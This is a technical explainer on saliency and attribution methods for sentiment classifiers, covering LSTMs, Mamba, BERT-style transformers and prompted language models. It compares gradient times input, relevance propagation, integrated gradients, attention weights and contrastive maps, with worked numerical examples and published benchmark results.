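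In the 2019 comparison, Arras and colleagues measured this pattern. They combined negations with words that the network classified as positive, and averaged the maps of 213 two-word phrases that it classified as negative. "Not good" stands for all of these phrases, though the negations used were "neither", "never", "nobody", "none" and "nor".

| Phrase | Class explained | Average scores, word by word |
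|---|---|---|
| not good | negative | +2.5, −1.4 |
| not very good | negative | +2.7, −0.3, −2.0 |
| very good | very positive | +1.1, +4.5 |

In "not good", "not" supports the negative class and "good" counts against it, for a total of about 1.1 in favour of that class. An unsigned map would highlight both words without showing that they have opposite effects.

The averages describe only the cases in which the network handled negation correctly. Before the researchers dropped the less reliable negations, the network classified 60% of the phrases as negative, 26% as neutral and 14% as positive. The scores also do not show whether "not" adds negative content of its own or changes the hidden state so that the network processes the next word differently. Part of the second effect would pass through gates, and this rule gives gates no score.

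Signed maps also help trace errors. The network labelled the sentence "it never fails to engage us" negative, although it is strong praise. In the map for that label, "fails" had most of the weight and "never" had almost no effect. Arras and colleagues tested shorter versions and found that the network classified "engages us" as positive and "never engages us" as negative, so it could recognise "never" in a simpler sentence. They suggest that the strong sentiment of "fails" outweighed the effect of "never" in the original.

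The error is consistent with a wider weakness in handling negation. When the researchers combined negations with negative words, the network classified 81% of the phrases as negative, 18% as very negative and 1% as neutral. It had evidently not learned that negating a criticism softens it, so the map of the misclassified sentence appears to be faithful to the network, even though a reader would find it odd. To diagnose such errors, the researchers recommend explaining the class the network chose rather than the correct one.

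### Gates in Mamba

The same questions return in state space models, the recurrent designs that have largely replaced the LSTM. In Mamba, the best known of them, the state changes as follows:

h_t = A_t × h_(t−1) + B_t × x_t

y_t = C_t × h_t

A_t works like a forget gate, B_t like an input gate, and C_t controls what the network reads from the state. The network computes all three from the input. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) applied gradient times input to Mamba and found three layers at which the total relevance changes during the backward pass.

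The first is the activation function SiLU, y = x × σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. Gradient times input assigns x a relevance of y + x² × σ′(x) instead of y. At x = 2, the output is 1.76 but the relevance is 2.18. MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, so the relevance of x equals the output, 1.76.

The second is the state update. Since A_t, B_t and C_t depend on the input, the gradient also flows through them, which adds terms. MambaLRP treats them as constants too, which assigns all the relevance to the signal. Some rules for attention in transformers use the same approach.

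The third is a gate at the end of each block, which multiplies the state update's output by a second value computed from the same input. The gradient counts this product twice, as in the opening example, and MambaLRP assigns half of it to each factor. A developer can make all three repairs by marking the relevant quantities as constants and then running gradient times input. With fast GPU code, one explanation of a short biography took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.97 seconds for integrated gradients with 30 steps.

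To test the maps, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues blanked out inputs one way from most to least relevant and then, in a separate run, from least to most relevant. They recorded the class score throughout each run and took the difference between the areas under the two curves. A larger difference means the map separates important inputs from unimportant ones more clearly. The text model had 130 million parameters and classified film reviews with 92% accuracy. The image model, Vision Mamba, reads the patches of a photograph as a sequence.

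| Method | Film reviews | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 1.22 |
| MambaLRP | 1.98 | 4.72 |
| MambaLRP without the SiLU repair | 1.94 | 4.62 |
| MambaLRP without the state-update repair | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| MambaLRP without the output-gate repair | 1.72 | 4.02 |
| MambaLRP with the output gate treated as a constant | 1.58 | 3.59 |

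Gradient times input passed both arithmetic tests on the LSTM but is nearly useless on Mamba, mostly because of the state update. More surprisingly, splitting relevance equally between the output gate and the signal, a rule that failed on the LSTM, works better on Mamba than giving it all to the signal. This may be because the two models' gates do different jobs. An LSTM's gate only scales the signal by a number between 0 and 1, whereas Mamba's output gate passes through SiLU, has no upper limit and can be slightly negative, so it can carry content of its own.

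The last two rows also show that conserving relevance does not guarantee a better map. Treating the output gate as a constant conserves relevance, but it scored lower than leaving the double count in place.

In the published examples, MambaLRP's map for a negative review concentrates on the words "so disgusting", while gradient-based maps spread their scores over the sentence. For one photograph, MambaLRP's map showed that a watermark had influenced the classification. Other methods' maps showed this only partly or not at all.

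Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, tested the plausibility of MambaLRP maps, not their faithfulness, by comparing maps of Vision Mamba with recordings of where people looked. On natural images, the maps covered almost exactly the same areas as the human gaze, but the intensities within those areas were almost uncorrelated with it. Agreement was much better on medical images.

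### An image as a sequence of patches

VMamba, another image classifier of this family, scans a grid of patch features in four orders along its rows and columns. It runs a separate recurrence for each order, with one patch per time step, and combines the results. On a 56 by 56 grid, the patch directly below another comes 56 steps later in a row-by-row scan, but only one step later in a column-by-column scan.

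Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, proposed a method for VMamba that does not treat the gates as constants. It explains the difference between the class score for the image and the score for a reference image, much as integrated gradients does. Constants such as b_j cancel in the difference, so no relevance gets stuck in them. When a product ab changes from its reference value a⁰b⁰, the change has three parts:

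Δ(ab) = b⁰ × Δa + a⁰ × Δb + Δa × Δb

Each factor receives the part due to its own change, plus half of the part that exists only because both changed. Suppose the gate and signal from the opening example, 0.9 and −0.6, had reference values of 0.5 and 0. The signal receives 0.5 × −0.6 + ½ × 0.4 × −0.6 = −0.42, and the gate receives −0.12.

This formula also shows how the older rules are related. If the reference sets the signal to zero but leaves the gate at 0.9, the signal receives the whole −0.54. If it sets both to zero, each receives −0.27. The choice between the two rules therefore depends partly on the baseline, that is, on whether "no information" means that only the signal is zero or that the gate is too.

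VMamba's state update includes a product of three factors, and MambaLIFT extends the rule by dividing the three-way interaction into thirds. Kakati and Puhan tried other exact divisions, which also conserve the total. Pairing two factors first hardly changed the map, with rank correlations above 0.99. Assigning each interaction to whichever factor changes last lowered the correlation to between 0.83 and 0.85.

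They compared MambaLIFT with an adaptation of MambaLRP on 1,000 photographs not used to tune either method, using the same kind of removal test. The versions of VMamba they studied have no output gate, so the half-each rule for Mamba's gate did not apply. When they replaced removed pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against 3.88 for MambaLRP on the smaller of two networks, and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger one. When they used a blurred copy instead, MambaLIFT's advantage almost disappeared. Each MambaLIFT explanation also took at least 3 seconds on the smaller network, compared with 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP.

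The choice of rule for the convolutional layers, which is unrelated to gates, made a bigger difference. In these layers, both methods can use a variant of the epsilon rule that gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the output. With contributions of 5 and −4, this variant might count the 5 as 6.25 before calculating the shares, so the two no longer come so close to cancelling. On the images used for tuning, the variant raised MambaLRP from 1.89 to 3.85 and MambaLIFT from 2.79 to 4.10, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had gained almost nothing from it on Vision Mamba.

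The choice of reference has an even larger effect on the saliency map. With a black, white or average-coloured reference, the score difference to be explained was almost the same, between 8.93 and 8.98. But the map from the average-coloured reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the map from the black reference and 0.22 with the map from the white one. Kakati and Puhan made this comparison without the extra weighting in the convolutional layers. Their main results average the maps from four random-noise references.

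MambaLIFT can also measure how much relevance passes through each part of the network, including its memory of earlier patches. In the first block, memory carried about a fifth of the relevance in the scan, and in most later blocks it carried more than half. In several blocks, the network read a patch out of memory an average of 24 to 41 scan steps after it entered.

Kakati and Puhan checked these figures by resetting parts of the smaller network to their reference values. Across images, a part's relevance poorly predicted the effect of resetting it, with rank correlations of 0.29 for the content entering the state, −0.09 for the input-dependent parameters that act as gates, and −0.11 for memory. With the noise references, memory received 30% of the score difference, but removing the memory of the image from every block raised the class score. The map divides up the score the network gave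 that image with all its parts interacting, and these shares do not predict what the score would be with one part missing.

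## How is importance assigned to tokens in a transformer?

A transformer multiplies each token's vector by an attention weight, much as a recurrent network multiplies its signals by gates, and it computes both the vector and the weight from the tokens. A word can therefore affect the class score through its own vector or by changing how much weight other words receive. Unlike in a recurrent network, a word's gradient does not have to pass through every word that follows, so an early word in a long review is not at a disadvantage.

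### From the class score to a word's embedding

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a common choice for sentiment classification. Its base version has 12 layers, and each layer updates the vectors of all the tokens. The attention step adds a weighted sum of information from every position to each vector:

y_j = x_j + Σᵢ pᵢⱼ vᵢ

Here x_j is the vector at position j before the step. The value vᵢ is the vector at position i multiplied by a matrix, and pᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share that position j takes from position i. To compute these weights, the layer computes a query from x_j and a key from each xᵢ, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and applies a softmax. BERT does this in several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The classifier computes the class score from the class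 token's vector after the last layer.

In the backward pass, the gradient takes four routes through an attention step:

- The residual connection, which is the x_j in the formula, passes it to the same position unchanged.
- The values pass it from position j to every position i, scaled by the attention weight.
- The keys carry the effect that a change in xᵢ has on the attention weights.
- The query carries the effect that a change in x_j has on them.

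The class token can take information directly from any position, so the path from a word 300 places away is as short as the path from a neighbouring word. BERT adds a position embedding to each word's embedding, and a model may learn through training to favour certain positions. However, the chain rule itself does not shrink the gradient with distance, as it does in a recurrent network through repeated multiplication by Jacobians.

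The gradient for a word's embedding differs from the gradient for the hidden vector above that word because every layer mixes information across positions. Suppose the first layer replaces the vector at "good" in "not good" with the average of the two words' vectors, and the class token then attends only to that position. Gradients for the hidden vectors assign all the importance to the position of "good", while gradients for the embeddings assign some to each word.

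The class score depends only on the class token's last-layer vector, so the gradient with respect to every other token's last-layer vector is exactly zero, even for words that affect the prediction. A word's importance score should therefore come from its embedding.

### One attention head in numbers

A single head with numbers in place of vectors shows what gradient times input does to attention. Suppose the class token's query is 1, and two words have keys and values of 2 and 0.614. The softmax gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so the head's output is:

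y = 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.614 = 1.723

Each word's number serves as both its key and its value, so the derivative has two terms:

∂y/∂xᵢ = pᵢ + pᵢ × (xᵢ − y)

The first term comes from the value and the second from the key. For the first word, the terms are 0.8 and 0.222, which add up to 1.022. For the second word, they are 0.2 and −0.222, which add up to −0.022. Multiplying these sums by the inputs gives 2.044 and −0.013, for a total of 2.030, which is more than the output of 1.723.

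The second word gets a negative score even though it adds 0.123 to the output. Increasing its number would also shift weight to it from the first word, which has the larger value. The query gets a score too, because a larger query would concentrate more weight on the first word. Its score of 0.307 brings the total to 2.338.

If the weights stay constant during the backward pass, only the value terms remain. The two words then get 1.6 and 0.123, which add up to the output exactly.

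However, these scores are no better at predicting what happens when a word is removed. If we mask the second word, the first gets all the weight and the output rises from 1.723 to 2. The effect of the second word is therefore −0.277, and gradient times input at least had the right sign. Holding the attention weights constant conserves the total but ignores that removing one word increases the weight on the others.

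### Why layer normalisation cancels the total

Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which keep the vectors at a similar scale. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation:

LN(x) = (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε)

A learned scale and shift usually follow. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. For the vector (3, 1), the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the result is (1, −1). Doubling the vector to (6, 2) gives (1, −1) again.

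Because of this, multiplying the layer's input by a number a slightly above 1 leaves the class score unchanged, so the derivative of S(ax) with respect to a is zero. By the chain rule, at a = 1 that derivative is:

Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ = 0

The left side is the token's total gradient times input, so it is zero at the input to the layer, no matter how important the token is.

BERT normalises the sum of the word and position embeddings before the first attention layer, so gradient times input on that sum gives every token a total of almost exactly zero. Multiplying the gradient by the word embedding alone gives a nonzero score, but the score for the rest of the sum cancels it out. Applying gradient times input to the vectors after that first normalisation avoids this problem.

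BERT normalises after each residual connection, so no path avoids the later normalisations. The total importance falls to almost zero at each one, and any total that reaches the embeddings comes from other places where importance is not conserved, such as the attention heads. The total at the embeddings is therefore a poor indicator of the class score, although the ranking of the words can still be useful.

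### Treating weights and normalisers as constants

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identified both problems in *XAI for Transformers*. They proved that an attention head adds twice the covariance between the query-key products and the values to the total. In the example, the keys equal the values, so the covariance is the variance of the values, 0.307, and the excess is 0.615. They also proved that layer normalisation passes on only the fraction ε / (Var(x) + ε) of the total. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶, this fraction is about a millionth.

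One method treats the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation layer as constants, then applies gradient times input. MambaLRP later adopted this approach. For attention, this is the same rule that assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate in an LSTM.

Ali and colleagues tested the remedy on film reviews, using classifiers that started from BERT's pretrained embeddings. The classifiers reached 81.3% accuracy on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and 88.1% on IMDB. In the first test, the researchers replaced all the words with an "unknown" token, restored them from the highest score to the lowest, and recorded the probability of the correct class (higher is better). In the second, they removed words starting with the smallest absolute score and measured the squared change in the class scores (lower is better).

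| Method | Restoring: IMDB | Restoring: SST-2 | Removing: IMDB | Removing: SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 0.708 | 0.712 | 1.65 | 2.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| Constant normalisers | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

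Most of the improvement came from the change to how normalisation is handled. Holding only the attention weights constant made little difference in the restoring test and slightly worsened results on IMDB. Gradient times input already did far better than random, so its individual scores were informative even though their total was not. The repaired method was also faster, taking 0.012 seconds per SST-2 sentence compared with 0.017, because its backward pass requires less computation.

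The same researchers used the method to look for bias in a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to classify sentiment on SST-2. They explained the difference between the positive and negative class scores, then collected the importance scores of people's names. Male and female names had similar distributions overall. But the names that pushed the prediction most strongly towards "positive" were mostly common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry", while those that pushed it most strongly towards "negative" included "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein". They did not swap names within sentences, which would have been a simple way to confirm the result.

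### Sending relevance through the softmax

When attention weights are treated as constants, queries and keys get no relevance. A word that matters only because it directs attention to other words therefore gets none, like a word that acts only through an LSTM's gate. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, proposed a form of relevance propagation that includes queries and keys.

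AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product of a weight and a value equally between the two. It then sends the weights' relevance back through the softmax. If zᵢ is a number that enters the softmax and pᵢ is the corresponding weight, the rule is:

R(zᵢ) = zᵢ × (R(pᵢ) − pᵢ × Σₖ R(pₖ))

AttnLRP propagates relevance through the softmax using gradient times input, calculated for the softmax alone. It divides the relevance of each query-key product equally between the query and the key. For normalisation layers, it uses the same rule as Ali and colleagues.

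In the example, the product of the first word's weight and value is 1.6, so the weight and value each receive a relevance of 0.8. The second word's product is 0.123, so its weight and value each receive 0.061. The softmax rule turns the weights' relevance of 0.8 and 0.061 into 0.222 and −0.068, and half of each result goes to the corresponding word's key. The table compares the results with those of the other methods.

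| Method | First word | Second word | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.044 | −0.013 | 0.307 | 2.338 |
| Constant attention weights | 1.600 | 0.123 | 0 | 1.723 |
| AttnLRP | 0.911 | 0.027 | 0.077 | 1.015 |
| Masking one word | 1.109 | −0.277 | – | – |

AttnLRP's scores add up to 1.015, so 0.708 of the output doesn't reach any input. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss on the grounds that a softmax has nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. With two tokens, for example, each gets a weight of 0.5. They compare this default to the constant in a linear layer, which also keeps some of the relevance. Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance, and in one example with a language model their scores grew to about 10¹⁵, which made the map look like random noise.

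The AttnLRP sentiment experiment used Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with an added linear classifier. Only this classifier was trained, and it reached 93% accuracy on IMDB. In the same two-way removal test as in the Mamba experiments, AttnLRP scored 2.50, compared with 1.72 for constant attention weights, 1.23 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for gradient times input. Integrated gradients used only 20 points on the path, the low end of the range its inventors recommend, so more points might have improved its score.

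### Why the better rule depends on the model

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on BERT and got a different result. The researchers masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the class score, and calculated how well each rule's map correlated with these changes. They also ran the two-way removal test. The table shows the results of both tests.

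| Method | Correlation: SST | Correlation: IMDB | Removal: SST | Removal: IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Masking one token | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On short sentences, constant weights matched single-token masking much better than the other rule did, but on full reviews the two rules matched it about equally well. Single-token masking may be a poor reference on IMDB, where the order it gave did much worse in the removal test than either rule (last row). A long review often repeats its opinion, so masking one strong word may change the prediction little while other strong words remain.

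You et al. then held the weights constant in some layers and used AttnLRP's rule in the rest. The correlation improved most when they held the weights constant in the middle and later layers. They suggest that attention there is often spread evenly, so the local slope of the softmax is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token.

They also showed that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order of multiplication. For example, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 can be computed in two ways. If a program computes (2 × 3) × 4 and splits the score equally between the two factors at each step, the three numbers get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they get 12, 6 and 6. You and colleagues trained a simplified attention model without a softmax on handwritten digits and multiplied its matrices in both orders. The outputs were identical, but the two AttnLRP maps had a correlation of only 0.79. Ordinary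 attention has a softmax between the products, so a program cannot regroup them this way, but the example shows that AttnLRP's scores depend on more than the function the model computes.

A grammatical task makes the differences between models clearer. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) had models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, then explained the difference between the two forms' scores. They counted how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens rated most important.

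| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.283 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.365 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.690 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.884 |

AttnLRP was clearly the best method on Llama but did worse than constant weights on GPT-2. On BERT, the plain gradient matched AttnLRP, while gradient times input was much worse. The cancellation in layer normalisation may explain part of that gap, since it affects the signed sum of the products but not the size of the gradient. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking differed between model families. The test assumes that a model which chooses the right verb form used the subject to do so, which seems likely but is not certain.

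Researchers are still extending these methods. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies relevance propagation to the graph of operations that software already records to compute gradients, so developers do not have to write a separate version for each architecture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that relevance propagation for transformers needs to account for position as well as words.

### Choosing a baseline for text

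Integrated gradients avoids special rules for attention but needs a baseline. In the example head, a zero baseline for both words gives exactly 1.6 and 0.123, the same scores as treating the attention weights as constant. The two methods agree here because the keys and values are equal and the query is fixed, so they won't generally agree in a full model.

A zero baseline can fail badly with layer normalisation. If the path shrinks the whole sum of a token's embeddings towards zero, normalisation undoes the shrinking except extremely close to zero, so the class score stays constant along nearly the whole path. A sum over evenly spaced points would then miss almost all of the contribution, an error that the completeness check reveals. It is safer to change only the word embeddings and keep the position embeddings, or to start from the vectors after the first normalisation.

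Two special tokens are also common baselines:

- The padding token fills the space after short texts in a batch. Transformers normally ignore it by setting its attention weights to zero. A row of padding tokens that the model does process is therefore unlike anything it saw in training.
- The mask token marks a hidden word that BERT learned to guess from its context during pretraining. It is more familiar to the model, but it represents an unknown word rather than no word. In "the acting was [hidden word]", the model may assume a likely adjective.

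Neither token guarantees a neutral class score. If a baseline of mask tokens scores 1.5 for "positive" and the review scores 4, the contributions add up to 2.5. A reader who thinks the map explains the whole 4 would misjudge the evidence in the words, so a published map should include the baseline's score.

Another problem is that most points on the straight path between embeddings correspond to no word. Discretised integrated gradients replaces the path with a chain of points close to the embeddings of real words, adjusted so that each entry of the embedding only increases or only decreases along the chain. These points are more realistic, but the scores can depend on which words the program chooses for the chain.

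Sequential integrated gradients also uses a straight path, but it moves one word at a time from the baseline to its actual embedding and leaves the rest of the sentence intact. This avoids nonsensical sentences in which every word is partway between the two. But by completeness, a word's total attribution equals the class score for the full sentence minus the score with that word replaced by the baseline. Occlusion with the same replacement gives the same total in one extra run per word, so the integral is useful only for dividing that total among the entries of the word's embedding.

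The sequential method uses the same zero baseline as before and changes only the path. In the example head, it gives the first word a score of 1.325 and the second a score of −0.039. The second word's score becomes negative because the first word now keeps its full value throughout, so any weight that shifts from the first word to the second lowers the output.

Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, found that integrated gradients gave stable maps for DistilBERT on SST-2, highlighting words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". Kancharla judged the maps by eye, so the finding is evidence that they look plausible. In contrast, experiments by You and colleagues found near-zero correlations on BERT. One possible cause is that they scaled every map to add up to 1, which reverses every sign when a map's original total is negative.

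### Separator tokens and pieces of words

BERT puts a class token before the text and a separator token after it. Both can receive large scores although neither is part of the review. Integrated gradients gives them a score of zero if the baseline keeps them in place, because they do not change along the path from baseline to input. Gradient times input and relevance propagation can still give them nonzero scores.

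Attention weights often favour tokens that express no sentiment, such as the class token and punctuation. Kancharla combined DistilBERT's attention weights across layers, a technique called attention rollout, and found that the map emphasised these tokens more than sentiment words. A head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a separator with a value of 0.01, and a weight of 0.1 to "dull" with a value of −3. The separator contributes 0.009 and "dull" contributes −0.3, even though the separator has nine times the weight.

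When relevance propagation gives a separator token a large score, hiding the token makes the map easier to read but removes part of the explanation. The separator's vector may hold information that earlier layers collected from the words, but the relevance of that information should flow back to those words. The method assigns the relevance that remains at the separator's own embedding to the token itself. A developer can leave the separator off the map and report its share of the relevance separately.

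Transformers also split rare words into pieces, so "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". For signed contributions, adding the pieces' scores keeps the total unchanged. If the pieces score 0.6, −0.1 and 0.3, adding them gives the word 0.8 and ranks it above an unsplit word with 0.5, while averaging them gives 0.27 and ranks it below. Choosing between adding and averaging can therefore change which word appears most important.

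For the plain gradient, Arras and colleagues use either the sum of the absolute derivatives or the squared norm, because both can be added across tokens. The ordinary norm cannot be added this way, since two pieces with norms of 3 and 4 have a joint norm of 5, not 7. Their squared norms of 9 and 16 do add up to the joint squared norm of 25. However, adding unsigned scores favours words with many pieces, because even noise accumulates. For occlusion, it makes more sense to remove all of a word's pieces together, because a missing piece may be able to be inferred from the others.

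### Are attention weights explanations?

Attention weights are attractive as an explanation because the model has already computed them and they add up to 1. The dispute over whether they explain anything began with recurrent networks and, as Bastings and Filippova point out, mostly concerned bidirectional LSTMs with a single layer of attention pooling.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. The paper tests both ideas on sentiment analysis and other tasks.

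They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB, the attention weights had an average τ of 0.37 with the gradients, which means that the two rankings put just over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order. The average τ between the attention weights and the effect of removing each word was about 0.30. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processed each word separately, the average τ with the gradients rose to about 0.65.

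The simple network's better result fits the earlier point about mixing, because each of its attention weights applies to a vector that contains information from only one word.

Jain and Wallace tested whether changing a trained model's attention weights changes its prediction. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the model's output at 0.01, a 1% probability of "positive". Randomly reordering the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

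This can happen when the hidden states all hold similar information. If three states would individually give scores of −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9, any weighted average falls between −2.1 and −1.9. Measuring changes in probability also makes the effect look smaller. A rise from 0.01 to 0.016 corresponds to a change of about 0.48 in the score before it is converted to a probability.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepts the correlation results but objects to how the attention weights were altered. A model computes these weights with parameters that it learned together with the rest of the network, so replacing the weights separately for each review doesn't produce another model that would make the same predictions. The paper also argues that attention can provide one explanation without being the only possible one.

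"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention. Giving every hidden state equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB and from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST. Sentiment analysis is therefore a weak test of whether attention weights explain predictions, because changing the weights will have little effect on a model that barely needs them.

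Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less than when Jain and Wallace altered them separately for each review. To compare how useful the weights were, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed them in a simple network that read each word without context. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | SST | IMDB |
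|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different attention | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights clearly help to find words that carry sentiment, but this does not show that the LSTM relied on those words as much as its weights suggest. In distinguishing chronic from acute anaemia, the deliberately different weights worked as well as the ordinary ones (0.932 against 0.931), so two models can make similar predictions with different and equally useful weights.

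Other experiments also cast doubt on whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's predictions. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes work from 2019 in which researchers had to remove many of the most heavily weighted tokens from Yelp and IMDB reviews before the prediction changed. Bastings and Filippova cite a method for training models to produce deceptive attention weights. They ask why anyone would use attention to find out which inputs mattered when saliency methods address that question directly.

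The 2019 LSTM experiments don't settle the question for transformers, which have many attention heads in each layer and residual connections that bypass them. Later evidence on transformers is no more encouraging. In the tests by Ali and colleagues, the last layer's attention weights did only slightly better than a random order at restoring sentiment. In the BERT experiments of You and colleagues, the correlation between attention rollout and the effect of masking tokens was just 0.08 on SST and 0.04 on IMDB. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) reports that preliminary experiments on BERT-like models gave little hope of finding even one layer or head whose weights look plausible to people.

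Attention weights also have no sign and do not depend on the class being explained. A sentiment classifier computes the same weights for a review whether the explanation is for "positive" or "negative", so they cannot show that "dull" supports one class and counts against the other. They do show where each head takes information from, which is useful for studying how that head works.

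## What changes when a language model gives the sentiment as its next word?

Unlike a classifier trained for sentiment, a general language model such as Llama 3.1 does not have one output for each class. To classify a review, a user prompts the model with the review and an instruction, such as "answer with the single word Positive or Negative". The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of entries or more, comes next. Anyone making a saliency map must therefore choose which part of this output to explain, and the map will cover the instruction as well as the review.

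These models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position takes information only from itself and earlier positions. Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, so the model reads its answer there. It takes the final vector y at that position and computes a logit for each token k with that token's own weights w_k, called its unembedding vector:

z_k = w_k · y

A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

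### Which number to explain

The obvious output to explain with a saliency map is the logit of "Positive", which corresponds to the class score in an ordinary classifier. The alternatives are the log-probability of "Positive", the difference between its logit and that of "Negative", and the whole distribution over next words.

In a simplified model, each word adds a fixed amount to each logit. The prompt contains the word "sentiment", and the review is "superb but slow", where "but" adds nothing. A third token, with a logit of 0, stands for every other answer. The last column gives gradient times input for the log-probability.

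| Word | Logit of "Positive" | Logit of "Negative" | Difference | Log-probability of "Positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentiment | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| superb | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| slow | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.12 |
| Total | 5.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | – |

A map of the "Positive" logit alone ranks "sentiment" first, with twice the score of "superb", although "sentiment" raises the logits of both answers equally. In a map of the difference between the "Positive" and "Negative" logits, "sentiment" scores zero. The map of the single logit also leaves out part of the effect of "superb", which lowers the "Negative" logit as well as raising the "Positive" one.

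The prompt word "sentiment" affects the prediction even though its score for the difference between the labels is zero. Without it, the logits would be 1.5 and −0.5, and the probability of "Positive" would fall from 0.88 to 0.74 as the third token became more likely. The word makes the model more likely to answer with one of the labels, an effect that the difference between them does not measure.

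The log-probability of "Positive" gives a map much like that of the difference. If the two labels hold all the probability, the derivative of the log-probability is the derivative of the difference multiplied by the probability of "Negative". Both maps then rank the words in the same order, but the log-probability map fades as the model becomes more confident in "Positive", as a map of the probability does.

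### Why this word and not another?

A contrastive explanation explains the difference between two outputs. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) applied this idea to text classifiers by projecting the model's representation of the input onto the part that separates two labels. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) extended it to saliency maps of next-word predictions.

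Yin and Neubig's main example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input for a single prediction usually gives the highest score to the word just before the predicted one, here "from". That word explains why the next word is a verb ending in "-ing", but not why the verb is "barking". When Yin and Neubig explained why GPT-2 chose "barking" rather than "crying", the map highlighted "dog". When they compared "barking" with "walking", it highlighted "stop".

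The calculation subtracts the alternative's output before taking the gradient:

contrastive gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂(z_target − z_alternative)/∂xᵢ

For gradient times input and occlusion, the result is one ordinary map minus the other. This is not true for the norm of the gradient. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (1, 3) have equal norms, so subtracting one map from the other gives 0. But the difference between the gradients is (2, −2), which has a norm of 4 when the norm is the sum of absolute values, as in Yin and Neubig's version.

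The test used pairs of sentences in which one earlier word determines the grammatical choice, such as "teenagers", which requires "themselves" rather than "herself". For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary maps did, and the advantage tended to grow with the word's distance from the prediction. Ordinary maps did not always beat random scores. The test assumes that the models based their predictions on the word that determines the correct form.

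Ten graduate students in machine learning also tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without a map, 64.0% with ordinary gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The gain of 1.6 percentage points from the ordinary to the contrastive map is small, given how much the two differ in what they explain.

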